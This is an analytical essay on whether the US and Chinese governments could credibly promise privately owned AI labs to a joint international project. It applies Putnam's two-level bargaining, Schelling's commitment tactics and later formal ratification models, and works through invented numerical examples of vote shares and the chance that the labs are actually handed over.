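# Two-level bargaining over private AI labs: what democratic governments can promise in a joint AI project

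## What pooling would ask of governments that do not own their labs

Pooling means placing countries' AI labs, or their models, chips and staff, under a joint international project. A handful of researchers have proposed versions of it as a way out of the race between the United States and China to build the most capable AI systems. Any such project would start with promises between governments, but in the United States the labs are private companies. A president who promised a lab to a foreign government would be promising shareholders' property and the work of employees who are free to quit.

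Suppose a US president tells China's leader that he will put the leading American labs into a joint project if Beijing puts in its own. *The AI Grand Bargain* (Buchanan and Collins, 2025) names Anthropic, Google, OpenAI and xAI as the leading American companies, and the US government owns none of them. If the Chinese side asks who will hand over the models and by what date, the president's answer will depend on founders, boards, cloud providers and thousands of engineers who have not agreed to the project.

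No government has made this offer. Full pooling exists only in designs on paper, and the talks between Washington and Beijing in 2026 concern much smaller things. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* discusses a dialogue on risk, and cites a former Biden administration official, Chris McGuire, who would go as far as "modest constraints on U.S. AI capabilities". Sheehan (2026), in *A Path Forward on AI Safety for the United States and China*, thinks binding, enforceable agreements are probably out of reach for now. OpenAI's head of global affairs, Chris Lehane, has suggested a body like the International Atomic Energy Agency that might include China, according to The Cairo Review's *Will Washington and Beijing Nationalize AI Labs?* Such a body would supervise labs but leave them with their owners.

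The most direct of these designs comes from Goldstein and Salib (2025), in *The Case for a Joint U.S.-China AI Lab*. They would merge the talent, knowledge and intellectual property of two of the most successful labs, one from each country, such as OpenAI and DeepSeek. Both governments would channel their AI investment into the merged lab, which would train one base model and tune a separate version for each country. The governments would split the computing power that runs the models roughly equally. Goldstein and Salib prefer a merger to a mutual promise to share models because either state could secretly build a better model and hand over a worse one. Access to the joint lab would remove that risk if the lab were the best in the world. The article focuses on whether the two governments could trust each other and leaves open how OpenAI's owners would come to consent.

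Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026), which its author calls work in progress, addresses the problem more directly. (AGI, artificial general intelligence, here means AI that can do essentially all economically useful work more cheaply than people.) The founding members would be the United States, with 52% of the votes, and eight allied countries. China would be encouraged to join later, on the presumption that Washington would refuse it as a founder. The project would pay one or more companies, such as Anthropic or Google DeepMind, to do the development, so the labs could stay private. But members would also agree to stop all other training of frontier models, so a lab that failed to win the contract would lose its main line of work and have strong reason to fight the treaty. The plan would let companies buy non-voting equity in the project,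 partly to make it easier for the private sector to accept.

### What could be pooled, and who holds it

Anthropic is the easiest lab to describe because it listed on the Nasdaq in November 2026 and had to publish how it works. Those disclosures show roughly what a president would have to collect.

Model weights are the numbers that a model learns in training, and anyone with a copy and enough chips can run the model. The lab holds them as a trade secret. Goldstein and Salib point out that copying software costs nothing, so sharing a model with China would be "effectively free". That may be true for the United States as a state, but the company would be giving its main product to a competitor. Much the same applies to research results, though an order to transfer files would miss a good part of them because the staff know things they haven't written down.

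Anthropic mostly rents its chips. thezvi's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* quotes the main contracts, which commit the company to paying $111 billion to Google, $110 billion to Amazon Web Services and $31 billion to Microsoft "regardless of actual usage". By the amended filing of November 2, its total commitments had grown to about $895 billion in purchases and leases, nearly all for computing and infrastructure, according to The Tech Portal's *Anthropic opens at $111.50, breaching $2Tn valuation, but has pared gains since* (2026). Moving this capacity into a joint project would therefore also require the consent of the cloud companies, some of which are Anthropic's rivals. In the filing, Anthropic warns investors about major cloud providers that sell competing models, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic S-1 Confronts Doomsday*.

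Anthropic employs about 5,300 people, by thezvi's count. A government can buy an AI company, but the researchers can still resign. Goldstein and Salib would respond by offering the highest pay and the most impressive colleagues. Forethought worries that the best American researchers might be reluctant to work for a government project.

Voting control of a lab would seem to bring its other assets with it, and at Anthropic that control is split in an unusual way. The seven co-founders jointly hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. The Long-Term Benefit Trust holds another single share that elects four of the seven directors. Public shareholders cannot outvote either, according to The Tech Portal. Amazon and Google each own stakes worth more than $100 billion at the offer price, but thezvi reports that their shares carry no votes. *Anthropic’s dual-class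 share structure borrows ideas from Mark Zuckerberg, Elon Musk* (Lichtenberg, 2026) compares the design with the ones those two men use. The other leading labs are structured differently, but the federal government controls none of the labs, including Anthropic. Google's lab sits inside Alphabet, whose founders hold shares with extra votes. xAI is part of SpaceX, which went public in June 2026, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). A nonprofit foundation controls OpenAI, which has Microsoft among its largest shareholders.

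The US government has ways to compel private labs to take part. According to Porcaro (2026), in *Could the United States Seize Anthropic at a Discount?*, it may take almost any private property, including corporate stock, if it pays just compensation. In his simplest case, compensation is the share price multiplied by the number of shares. For Anthropic at its offer price, that would be about $1.1 trillion, though Porcaro suspects the government could get control for a good deal less. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) suggests a cheaper route, in which the president uses the Defense Production Act to make companies accept government contracts and to divert scarce computing power from everyone else. Owners would surely contest either move in court, and Congress would have to fund a purchase.

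Governments can forbid something more reliably than they can get a firm to contribute. The US Commerce Department restricted exports of two Anthropic models in 2026 and lifted the restrictions in late June. An order like that can keep a model out of China, but it cannot make a research team do good work in a joint lab. The allies face the same limit in Forethought's plan, where they gain leverage by threatening to withhold chipmaking machines. The Dutch machines come from ASML, a private company. The Netherlands can refuse an export licence, but a joint project would need ASML to expand production, and that takes the company's cooperation. Firms can also find ways around prohibitions. China Focus' *The Window Before the Workarounds* recounts how administrations of both parties used tariffs and export controls to pull American firms out of China, and how most firms rerouted instead.

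### Putnam's two-level game

In *Diplomacy and domestic politics*, the political scientist Robert Putnam (1988) gives a general account of negotiators in this position. He describes a leader bargaining at two tables. Foreign counterparts sit at one, and legislators, agencies, interest groups and the leader's own political advisers sit at the other. A move that makes sense at one table can be ruinous at the other, but the leader has to make the same move at both. Putnam quotes Robert Strauss, the US trade representative during the Tokyo Round of trade talks, who recalled spending as much time negotiating with American industry, unions and Congress as with foreign governments.

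Putnam splits international negotiation into two stages. At Level I the negotiators bargain and reach a tentative agreement. At Level II each side's constituents separately decide whether to accept it. He admits that real negotiations are less orderly, since the expected reaction at home shapes the talks from the beginning and can end them early. The American and Iranian governments both seem to have wanted their arms-for-hostages deal in the 1980s, but the negotiations collapsed without any vote once the public learned of them.

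Ratification links the two levels, and Putnam uses the term broadly. It covers the two-thirds vote a treaty needs in the US Senate, as well as any other domestic decision needed to endorse or carry out an agreement. In his example, a debtor country's government accepts an austerity programme from the International Monetary Fund. If labour unions withhold the cooperation the programme needs, ratification has failed, regardless of what parliament did. The process doesn't have to be democratic either. In 1930, Japan's military had a special say over the London Naval Treaty. Beijing therefore has a Level II as well, even if its labs have a different relationship with the state.

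The theory is useful for pooling because it defines ratification this broadly. A lab that declines to hand over its weights, or a cloud company that will not reassign its chips, is in the position of Putnam's unions. An American lab has already refused its own government. Citing Politico, Newsbeast's *Η Anthropic εισάγεται στο χρηματιστήριο και προειδοποιεί τους επενδυτές* reports that Anthropic would not allow the use of its tools in certain offensive operations, and that the Pentagon then labelled the company a supply-chain risk. A president who had promised those uses to an ally would have had trouble delivering them. On the day of Anthropic's stock market listing, its chief executive, Dario Amodei, said, "We will not bend to either business or political pressure." Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* makes clear that he was talking about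 the pace of training and release, so his statement is only weak evidence of how he would answer a request to join a joint project.

Putnam adds the formal rule that both sides must ratify the identical text, so constituents can only vote it up or down, and an amendment counts as a rejection unless the other side accepts it. If a lab agreed to contribute its models on condition that the weights never left its own servers, the president would have to take that condition back to Beijing for approval.

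A side's win-set is the set of all Level I agreements that would pass at home. Both sides can ratify a deal only if it lies in both win-sets. As an invented example, imagine that the only open issue is the share of the project's chips that goes to China. Beijing could ratify any share of 30% or more, and the American side any share up to 40%. Each limit is that side's floor, the worst terms it could still get ratified. Any share between 30% and 40% can pass in both countries. If the American limit were 25%, no share could pass in both, however well the two leaders got on. Putnam thinks something like this happened before the Falklands war, when one capital or the other kept rejecting the tentative agreements that British and Argentine negotiators had reached.

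Each side's floor depends on the no-agreement outcome, meaning what that side is left with if there is no deal. Constituents compare a proposal with having no deal, rather than with the best deal they can imagine. The less they would lose by walking away, the smaller the win-set. For Anthropic's shareholders, walking away from a joint project means keeping a company that took in almost $17 billion in one quarter and that the market valued at around $2 trillion on its first day of trading. Someone who accepts Goldstein and Salib's argument sees the same outcome as a race in which coming second "could mean annihilation". Both sit at the American domestic table, but they would ratify very different treaties.

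### Weakness or leverage

These constraints could weaken or strengthen a democratic government's bargaining position. The president can sign any agreement, but if founders, cloud companies or Congress can stop the transfer, a sensible counterpart will concede less for his signature than for that of a leader who can give orders. He lacks deliverability, the likelihood that a government can carry out what it has promised. The Schelling conjecture, by contrast, holds that a negotiator who is visibly constrained at home gets better terms abroad because he cannot concede more.

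The chip example can show both effects. Suppose American cloud companies will block any deal that gives China more than 33%, and everyone knows it. The only possible deals then give China between 30% and 33%, and all of them are better for the United States than the 35% the two sides might otherwise have agreed on. Now suppose nobody knows it. The president signs at 38%, the companies refuse, and he breaks his word without meaning to. Putnam expected the American separation of powers to work in both directions, giving US negotiators more bargaining power while making "potential partners warier about dealing with the Americans". The question for pooling is when private ownership of the labs gives the Western side leverage, and when it only makes its promises less credible.

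Existing research on AI agreements offers limited help, because much of it treats each country as a single player. *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025), for example, models the choice to enter an AI treaty as a game between two players. Each compares the value of cooperation with its chance of winning the race, the value of winning and the probability of catastrophe. With plausible values, even a player with an 80% chance of winning may do better to join, and if the leader still hesitates, the laggard can offer concessions. The model is useful for estimating how a country would fare without an agreement. But the leader in it is a state, and a concession that satisfies the state may do nothing for the company that has to give up its weights. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (2026) likewise considers treating the most important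 nations as rational actors with measurable beliefs and utilities.

Work on the US–China dialogue pays more attention to what happens inside each country. Sheehan expects the most important decisions to be made within the two countries rather than between them. Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* stresses that private firms drive frontier AI, and that neither government has the bureaucracy needed to carry out agreements about it. No published work appears to apply two-level games to pooled AI labs, so the application here is an inference from Putnam's theory and from other kinds of negotiation.

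The inference is a stretch in at least one respect. In Putnam's main case, the Bonn economic summit of 1978, Jimmy Carter promised to lift controls on American oil prices. Congress resisted, but Carter eventually lifted them by administrative decision, which he could do because the controls were the government's own. The weights, chips and researchers in a pooling deal do not belong to the government in that way.

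## When a constraint at home wins better terms abroad

*An Essay on Bargaining*, by the economist Thomas Schelling (1956), gives the classic explanation of why a negotiator might want less freedom. It studies the part of a negotiation in which more for one side means less for the other, and leaves aside the search for changes that help both. In Schelling's example, a buyer values a house at $20,000. Suppose the seller would accept anything above $14,000. Any price in between is better for both of them than no sale. Each would give way rather than lose the deal, and each knows that about the other, so these facts alone don't determine the price. Schelling argues that expectations determine it, because people make the final concession when they believe the other side won't.

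A buyer who can make himself unable to concede therefore has an advantage. Schelling's buyer wants to pay no more than $16,000. Saying so achieves little because the seller knows he would pay more. But suppose he makes an enforceable bet with a third party, under which he forfeits $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. At a price of $16,500, the house would cost him $21,500, more than it is worth to him. The seller can take $16,000 or lose the sale. The forfeit has to be large enough. If it were only $2,000, the buyer would still rather pay $17,500 than walk away, so a patient seller could hold out for that price.

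The bet works only if the seller sees and understands it. Otherwise the buyer gives up his flexibility and gains nothing. Schelling imagines two people who bargain by letter and can each sign a binding final offer before the other's letter arrives. If the buyer signs at $16,000 while the seller signs at $19,000, there is no sale, though both wanted one.

The constraint also has to lie outside the negotiator's control. Schelling's second buyer is an agent whose board has authorised him to pay $16,000 and cannot meet again for several months. Schelling thinks the US government can be in the same position. If the executive branch is free to make the best arrangement it can, its foreign partners expect it to concede rather than end the talks, and it "may be unable to make any position stick". If a law fixes its position and Congress will clearly not reconvene in time to change it, its partners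 face a firm limit. A foreign government that expected Congress to meet the following week could wait for a change in the law.

A constraint that the negotiator cannot lift himself may still fail, because the other side might get someone else to lift it. Schelling points out that the seller could offer the third party in the bet a small sum to release the buyer. If the third party refuses, the seller sells at $16,000 and the third party collects nothing. The seller then just haggles with the third party instead of the buyer. Schelling's remedy is to bet with so many people that bringing them all into the negotiation costs too much.

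Finally, the constraint must still allow a deal that the other side prefers to no deal. If the seller's own minimum were $17,000, the bet would prevent a sale even though any price between $17,000 and $20,000 would have benefited both sides. Schelling notes that a commitment can go beyond what the other side is able to concede and end in stalemate.

Schelling's examples from politics and industry are less exact than the bet. Union officials who expect management to offer $1.60 an hour may persuade their members that it could pay $2. Once the members believe this, the officials can no longer accept much less than $2, and management faces a strike that the union leadership cannot call off. Schelling admits that an observer can seldom tell whether people use such a tactic on purpose, by instinct or by accident, so examples like this one illustrate the argument but are weak evidence for it.

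Schelling took the argument further in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1960), where he traces a negotiator's power to "a manifest inability to make concessions", in a passage that Putnam quotes. In *Strategic Ratification*, Humphreys takes the name "Schelling conjecture" from Helen Milner's 1997 work.

### How a smaller win-set first helps and then causes deadlock

Putnam used a single line to illustrate the conjecture and its main danger. The left end is the best outcome for country X, and the right end is the best outcome for country Y. X will ratify anything to the left of a point X1, and Y will ratify anything to the right of a point Y1. Y1 lies to the left of X1, so the two win-sets overlap between those points.

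Now suppose that Y requires a larger majority for ratification. Its minimum moves right, from Y1 to Y2, which rules out the worst outcomes Y might have had to accept. If Y then requires unanimity, its minimum moves right again, to Y3. That point lies beyond X1, so the negotiators are deadlocked.

The figure shows which agreements remain possible, but not which one the negotiators would choose. Suppose, with invented numbers, that Washington and Beijing are dividing 100 points of control over a joint AI project, where each point is one per cent of the votes on its board. The United States needs at least 40 points, because with fewer it would do just as well without a deal. China will leave it at most 70. If the two sides evenly split the 30 points between those limits, the United States gets 55.

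Then Congress passes a law that raises the American floor to 60, so 55 is no longer possible. Two results could plausibly replace it. If the law only rules out worse terms, the sides move to the nearest permitted result, 60. If they treat 60 and 70 as the new ends of the range and meet halfway, they settle on 65.

| US floor | China's limit | Result if the floor only rules out worse terms | Result if the sides halve the remaining range |
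|---|---|---|---|
| 40 | 70 | 55 | 55 |
| 50 | 70 | 55 | 60 |
| 60 | 70 | 60 | 65 |
| 75 | 70 | No deal | No deal |
| 60 | 58 | No deal | No deal |

The difference between 60 and 65 comes from the no-agreement outcome. The Nash bargaining solution, a standard model of an even split, picks the division that maximizes the product of the two sides' gains over having no deal. If *s* is the American share, the product before the law is (*s* − 40) × (70 − *s*), which is largest at 55, where each side gains 15 points. If the law changes what the president may sign but leaves the United States no better off without a deal, the formula stays the same. The product falls as *s* rises above 55, so the model picks the lowest share the law permits, 60. At that share the United States already gains 20 points to China's 10, and Beijing has no reason to give more.

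The United States might really do as well with no deal as with 60 points if American labs had pulled so far ahead that the country expected to do well alone. The formula would then become (*s* − 60) × (70 − *s*), and the answer would be 65, which gives each side five points more than it would get with no deal. The two cases also differ for a smaller change, such as a floor of 50. If the floor only rules out worse terms, it has no effect, because 55 already satisfies it. If the no-agreement outcome also improves to 50, the American share rises to 60.

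Schelling notes in a footnote that the worst terms a party is free to accept may be far better for it than stalemate, whereas in textbook cases they are no better than having no deal. Congress's floor of 60 is an example if no deal is still worth only 40, and the president will then badly want a deal even at 60. The American side has an obvious reason to tell Beijing that the country would be fine without a deal, even when it wouldn't be.

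Who negotiates could matter for the same reason. Suppose the senators with the deciding votes think 60 points is no better than walking away, while the president would settle for 40. If the president negotiates, his willingness to accept less keeps the result near 60. A negotiator who shared the senators' view might get 65. Putnam similarly suggests that, considering only how the gains are divided, a country might do better by sending "a mere clerk" to negotiate.

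A floor of 75 ends the talks because China will go no higher than 70. A more worrying case is a floor of 60, which would look sensible to a Congress that believed China's limit was 70 but would also end the talks if the limit turned out to be 58. Without that floor, the two sides would have split the range from 40 to 58 and agreed on 49, each gaining nine points.

Suppose Congress has to set the floor at 60 before anyone knows whether China's limit is 70 or 58, and cannot change it later. With the floor, the United States gets 60 if the limit is 70, and its no-agreement value of 40 if the limit is 58. Without the floor, it gets 55 or 49 respectively. The floor raises the average American result only if the chance that China's limit is 70 is more than about 64%. It would be hard for Congress to be that sure, since Putnam reports that governments usually judge one another's domestic politics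 badly. The calculation also counts only American points. The floor leaves China worse off in both cases, and if the talks fail, third countries lose any benefit they might have had from cooperation.

### What the formal models assume and find

A smaller win-set can rule out good agreements as well as bad ones, even when the talks succeed. Suppose Beijing would give Washington 68 points in return for keeping the model weights in a neutral country. A law that forbids moving the weights out of the United States shrinks the American win-set, but it removes what might have been the best deal available. According to Humphreys, doubts of this kind led researchers to build a series of formal models to establish when ratifiers matter and whom they help. In these models, a ratifier is anyone at home who must consent to an agreement.

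The early models were quite close to the 100-point example. In Iida's *When and How do Domestic Constraints Matter?* (1993), negotiators divide a pie and each player cares only about their own share. The ratifier can influence the smallest acceptable share but otherwise only votes yes or no. By Humphreys' account, Iida solved the negotiators' problem cooperatively, meaning that a formula fixes the division, rather than a sequence of offers and refusals. Mo's 1995 article on "agent veto" also assumes that players care only about their own share. Milner and Rosendorff (1997) study elections and divided government as constraints on trade liberalisation, and give their negotiators preferred positions in a space of policies instead of shares of a pie.

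*The Logic of Two Level Games with Endogenous Domestic Coalitions* (Mo 1994) lets domestic players do more than vote. The players divide a pie into four parts, and someone who rejects a division may later get to propose one. A foreign government that rejects an offer could therefore face a more demanding negotiator in the next round. This makes delay less valuable to it, so it accepts terms that are better for the current negotiator. The result is a version of the Schelling conjecture, but Mo also finds that a domestic player with a veto can do harm by becoming more demanding. Humphreys found that these results depend on the chance that the negotiator will change. When he set the probability that a ratifier becomes a proposer to zero, the constraints had no effect in either direction.

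An American president is most likely to be replaced as negotiator through an election. Humphreys describes a 1997 model by Hayes and Smith in which voters don't ratify anything but can replace the leader with a rival who is less willing to concede. The leader can point to this rival when asking for better terms, but the rival can hurt the leader even without changing how the leader bargains. *In the Shadow of Elections* (Smith 2022) extends this work to agreements that governments negotiate before an election and may renegotiate afterwards. For a joint AI project that takes years to build, this seems more realistic than a single vote. A floor of 60 that lasts only until the next Congress wouldn't bind either government for the life of the project.

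#### Constraints on both sides

China would also have limits, but in most of the early models only one side can be constrained. In the 100-point example, suppose the American floor rises from 40 to 50 while China's limit falls from 70 to 60. Splitting the range evenly still gives the United States 55 points, so neither side has gained anything. But the range has shrunk from 30 points to 10, so a smaller mistake about the other side's limit would be enough to end the talks.

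*International Bargaining with Two-Sided Domestic Constraints* (Tarar 2001) models negotiations in which both sides face constraints at home. If one negotiator's constraint is high and the other's is low or medium, the more constrained negotiator gets a better deal than if neither had a constraint, and the other gets a worse one. The conjecture that a constraint at home wins better terms abroad therefore still holds, but the advantage depends on the difference between the two sides' constraints. A constraint from Congress would help a US president most if the Chinese government clearly had room to make concessions.

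That result depends on each side knowing the other's constraint. Tarar finds that the opposite of the conjecture can occur under incomplete information. In one equilibrium (a set of strategies where neither side gains by changing its own alone), the two sides delay agreement and both are worse off than if neither had been constrained. He adds that a high constraint can still be an advantage under incomplete information.

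Putnam points out that each negotiator knows more about politics at home than the other side does, and has a reason to exaggerate the difficulties there. Suppose the American floor really is 60, but Beijing suspects a bluff and offers 55. The president has to refuse. Beijing waits to see whether he will come back, and for months the joint project produces nothing while the race between the labs continues. A deal at 60 was available all along, but the president had no easy way to prove that the floor was real. Beijing might even feign doubt about American ratification to get a more generous offer, a tactic Putnam notes.

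#### Promises made in public before the talks

Leaders can also create a constraint on purpose. In the model in Leventoğlu and Tarar (2005), *Prenegotiation Public Commitment in Domestic and International Bargaining*, negotiators gain leverage by publicly promising their constituents a result before talks begin, if breaking the promise would hurt them politically at home. For example, a president who has told voters that America will hold 60% of the votes in a joint project would lose support by accepting 55%, and the other side knows this.

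But the foreign leader can make a public promise too. Levenotoğlu and Tarar find that when the two leaders face fairly similar penalties for breaking their word, they are in a prisoner's dilemma, in which each is better off making a promise whatever the other does, but both end up worse off than if neither had. In an invented example, a president who makes the only public promise gets 60 points instead of 55. If China's leader has promised his own public that America will get no more than 50, the two promises cannot both be kept. The sides may still settle at 55, but both leaders will then have broken their word to their constituents.

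In *Bargaining as a Struggle Between Competing Attempts at Commitment*, Dutta (2023) is somewhat more optimistic, finding that bargaining need not end in stalemate when both sides try to bind themselves. Following Schelling, he models commitment as coming from what a bargainer would lose by conceding, and the players' own demands determine how firmly they can commit. In his model, bargainers who are familiar with each other agree immediately. As the loss from conceding becomes very high, the model predicts a single division of the gains, given by a standard formula called the Kalai solution. It is doubtful that Washington and Beijing are familiar bargainers in the relevant sense, though, since they have never negotiated over anything like a shared frontier lab.

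#### Ratifiers who think ahead

Most of these models assume that the ratifier compares the offer with the status quo and then votes, which Humphreys thinks is a mistake. If Congress rejects a treaty, the president may go back and negotiate another, and members of Congress know that when they vote. A senator might reject an offer of 55 points, even though she prefers it to having no project, because she expects a later offer of 60.

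In Humphreys' model, two negotiators take turns making offers. An offer takes effect only if the other negotiator accepts it and the ratifier then approves it. After a rejection, play moves to the next round, and everyone values a deal less the later it comes. Humphreys assumes that no agreement is the worst outcome for every player, including the ratifier. Under that assumption, traditional models predict that ratifiers have no influence, because they prefer any deal to the status quo.

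Humphreys finds that ratifiers do have influence, and that it mostly supports the conjecture that a constraint at home wins better terms abroad. If the ratifier would rather wait for one negotiator's offer than accept the other's now, the first negotiator gets a better deal and the other a worse one. The ratifier must care about the result for this to happen. If two negotiators divide a dollar and she receives nothing either way, she has no reason to hold up the deal. Once she receives even a small part of one negotiator's share, her patience can change the outcome.

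We can put numbers on this using one of Humphreys' examples. Suppose the foreign and home negotiators both value a dollar in the next round at 90 cents today. When the foreigner makes the offer, the home side gets about 47 cents of each dollar at stake. Suppose the home side also needs the approval of a ratifier who shares slightly in its gains and is more patient, valuing next round's dollar at 99 cents. If *f* is the foreign negotiator's value for next round's dollar and *r* is the ratifier's, the home side's share becomes *r*(1 − *f*) / (1 − *fr*), or about 91 cents. The foreigner is in effect bargaining with the ratifier, and the home negotiator's impatience no longer matters. Real ratifiers are unlikely to have so large an effect, but its direction is relevant to pooling because a president thinking about the end of his term may be in a hurry, while the owners of a profitable lab can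 wait.

The labs' owners don't fit the assumption that no agreement is the worst outcome, because without a deal they keep a very valuable company. The assumption fits much better for members of Congress who fear an uncontrolled race. Humphreys accepts Hammond and Prins's earlier finding that almost anything can happen when ratifiers are content with the status quo. A ratifier may help either negotiator or hurt both, and may help a weak bargainer in a setting where the same ratifier would hurt a strong one. He also discusses a model in which ratifiers have an attractive alternative to the deal, and constraints can benefit a president who values everything the country wins but harm a prime minister who gains mainly from what goes to his own constituency. That possible harm is relevant to a joint project because America's allies would send several prime ministers to the negotiation.

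Humphreys' most useful result for private labs concerns negotiations over more than one issue. A negotiator gains from a ratifier who is more extreme than he is on the issue that divides the two countries. If the dispute is about American control, a Congress that wants even more control than the president does should help him. But a negotiator loses from a ratifier who disagrees with him on an issue the two governments don't dispute, because the other side can win her approval by conceding on that issue instead of the disputed one. Suppose both governments want the lab's owners to receive modest compensation, but the owners want much more. Beijing could win their approval by offering higher licence fees, which would go to the shareholders, without increasing the American vote share.

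The ratifier can even make both governments worse off. In another of Humphreys' examples, one negotiator has to change an offer to satisfy the ratifier, and the change hurts both negotiators. The payoff of the negotiator making the offer falls from 10 to 9.7, and the other's falls from 9 to 8.3. This happens when the negotiators are very impatient and what they are dividing is hard to split. The example is extreme, since a payoff in the next round is worth only 40% of the same payoff now, and Humphreys treats it as an exception. It may be less exceptional for frontier AI, where both governments might fear delay and model weights are hard to hand over in part, but that is speculation.

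### What the conjecture requires of a pooling deal

A statute fixing the minimum American vote share comes closest to the constraint Schelling described. Beijing could read it, and the president could not change it alone. But Schelling's Congress was not going to reconvene in time, whereas a modern Congress can amend a law at almost any point during long talks. Beijing would have to judge whether Congress would still insist on 60 percent after months of deadlock, when 55 percent was on offer and members believed that no deal would leave the country worse off. Members might well give in if they saw the alternative as a dangerous race. The law is most believable when Congress is comfortable with no deal, but Congress is then also less likely to approve one.

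Constraints that come from the labs are harder for a foreign government to see. Anthropic's voting structure and main cloud contracts are public, but the lowest price its founders would accept for handing over their models is not. A lab that has never listed its shares may disclose very little. Beijing can verify that the founders have a veto, but not the president's claim about what they would veto. In Tarar's analysis, a constraint at home can become a disadvantage under this kind of uncertainty.

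The number of companies may help the president. If one lab's investors were the only obstacle, Beijing could try to buy their consent, much as Schelling's seller approaches the third party in the bet. It would be much harder to settle separately with founders, the Long-Term Benefit Trust and several competing cloud providers, some with different demands. Schelling makes the same point about betting with many people. Having many companies involved helps the president only if their combined demands still leave China with something it prefers to no deal.

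The floor also has to cover what the two governments care about. Schelling observes that negotiators can weaken a commitment by broadening the subject of the negotiation or by replacing one benefit with another that nobody can measure against it. He gives "proportionate contributions" as an example of a phrase loose enough to allow this. In a joint AI project, China could accept a 60% American vote share and ask in return for the right to approve large training runs. The deal would meet Congress's floor, but the president would lose much of the control that the floor was meant to protect. A floor on votes, on who runs the chips and on who may copy the weights would be harder to get around, but it would also exclude more deals.

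Secrecy is another obstacle. Schelling says a leader can stake his reputation on an outcome only if constituents will learn both what he demanded and what he got. Two governments pooling their most capable AI systems would probably want to keep many of the terms secret, because those terms would cover security and technical access. A president would find it easier to commit himself credibly to a public vote share than to a secret limit on Chinese engineers' access to a data centre.

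The people at home must also want roughly what their negotiator wants, only more of it. Putnam calls this a homogeneous conflict, as when senators disagree about how hard to push China but agree that more American control is better. Pooling would probably also produce what he calls heterogeneous conflict. Some legislators would oppose a joint project as too generous to China, while others might oppose any government project that gathered so much power in one place. The first group could be satisfied with 65 points, but the second might like the deal less as American control grew. *Group Bargaining* (Yoo and Sethi, 2024) examines a related problem, how the rules for bargaining inside a country affect its bargaining power abroad when a treaty creates winners and losers within each country. For the labs, those rules would include who gets compensation if one company wins the project's main contract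 and the others have to stop training.

Division at home can make agreement easier. Putnam gives an example with two possible deals, A and B. Suppose 45% of constituents would accept only A, another 45% would accept only B, and the remaining 10% prefer B but would accept either. Both deals can win a majority against no agreement. If instead 90% would accept only A, then A is the only deal that can pass. The divided country has the larger win-set, so it is easier to reach a deal with, but its negotiator also has less excuse to refuse B. The conjecture predicts better terms for the united country if the other side would accept A.

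Complex ratification rules may give governments other than Washington leverage too. Meunier applies the Schelling conjecture to trade talks between the European Union and the United States, and credits the EU's frequent successes to its unusual institutions. If European governments joined a pooling project, an ally whose consent the president also needed might use his own argument about constraints at home against him. Schelling expected democracies and totalitarian governments to differ in how easily they could tie themselves to public opinion, but his argument does not limit the tactic to one side.

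The most useful constraint would make it certain that the United States would ratify a deal worth 60 points and reject one worth 59. Putnam calls a win-set with such a sharp edge "kinky". He thinks the edge may be more credible at an even split, because constituents accept that result more easily. He also suggests submitting a trial agreement for ratification so that the other side can watch it fail. A president could do that with a treaty in the Senate, but it's less clear how he would do it with a lab's staff, who might approve the terms and then resign once the project began. Beijing would have good reason to believe that the staff would reject a bad deal, but it would also need to know that they would carry out a deal they had approved.

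## Being unable to accept a deal and being unable to deliver one

A law that sets a minimum American vote share limits which deals a president may sign, while private ownership of the labs limits what he can deliver after signing. If the law bars him from accepting less than 60% of the votes, Beijing gets worse terms but still receives everything the treaty lists. But if he cannot make the labs take part, Beijing may never receive the models, chips and researchers it made the deal to get.

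Schelling treats refusing and promising as separate abilities. His house buyer's bet is a commitment to a third party, and it works because the seller cannot release him from it. A promise is a commitment to the other side, and bargainers need one whenever an agreement leaves somebody an incentive to cheat. Schelling's example is the right to be sued, which textbooks list among the privileges of corporations. A company that nobody could sue would struggle to borrow money or sign contracts, so he calls this right "the power to make a promise". People who lack that power may lose a bargain that both sides want. A kidnapper might want to free his prisoner, and the prisoner might be willing to promise not to inform on him, but neither can find a way to make the promise binding.

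A US president could be well placed to refuse a deal but poorly placed to deliver one. A statute would help him refuse 55% of the votes, but it would give Beijing no way to make a private company transfer its model weights.

Fearon (1998), in *Bargaining, Enforcement, and International Cooperation*, argues that nearly all cooperation between states involves both a bargaining problem and an enforcement problem. Governments first choose among several agreements that they all prefer to no deal but rank differently. Then they have to hold each other to the one they chose. The Schelling conjecture concerns the choice of agreement. Humphreys found broad support for it, but in his model a deal takes effect as soon as the ratifier approves it, so nobody can fail to deliver.

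The two problems also affect each other. Fearon finds that agreements are easier to enforce when governments expect to deal with one another for a long time, because each side can punish cheating later. But the terms will also last longer, so each side has more reason to hold out for better ones. If both governments expected a joint AI lab to run for decades, they might find it very hard to agree on terms, even though the agreement would be fairly easy to enforce.

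### What doubt about delivery costs

An invented example shows how much delivery matters. Pooling is worth 100 to Beijing if the United States delivers its labs, and nothing if it doesn't. Beijing must first make a contribution worth 70 to it, which it cannot recover. Having no deal is worth 0. The example assumes that delivery is all or nothing, that both sides agree on the odds, and that Beijing cares only about its average result.

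If *p* is the chance that the United States delivers, Beijing expects to gain 100*p* − 70, so it accepts only if the chance is at least 70%. At 90% it expects to gain 20. At 60% it expects to lose 10, so it needs a side payment (an extra benefit offered to win its consent) of at least 10, which it must receive whether or not the United States delivers. If the payment depended on delivery, it would have to be about 17.

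Suppose also that Beijing's contribution is worth 70 to the United States and that the United States loses 40 by handing over the labs.

| Chance of delivery | Beijing's expected gain | US expected gain | Total gain | US gain if the sides split the total evenly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100% | 30 | 30 | 60 | 30 |
| 90% | 20 | 34 | 54 | 27 |
| 70% | 0 | 42 | 42 | 21 |
| 60% | −10 | 46 | 36 | 18 |

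Before any side payment, the United States appears to do better as it becomes less reliable, because it keeps Beijing's contribution and sometimes avoids having to deliver its own. But Beijing knows the odds and will ask for better terms. If the two sides split the total gains evenly, the American share falls from 30 when delivery is certain to 18 when the chance of delivery is 60%.

A floor works differently because it can shift gains from one side to the other without reducing the total. Suppose delivery is certain but Congress will approve the deal only if Beijing contributes another 10. Beijing now contributes 80 for something worth 100, which is still better than no deal. The American gain rises from 30 to 40 and Beijing's falls from 30 to 20, so the total is still 60. The vote-share law had the same effect in the 100-point example.

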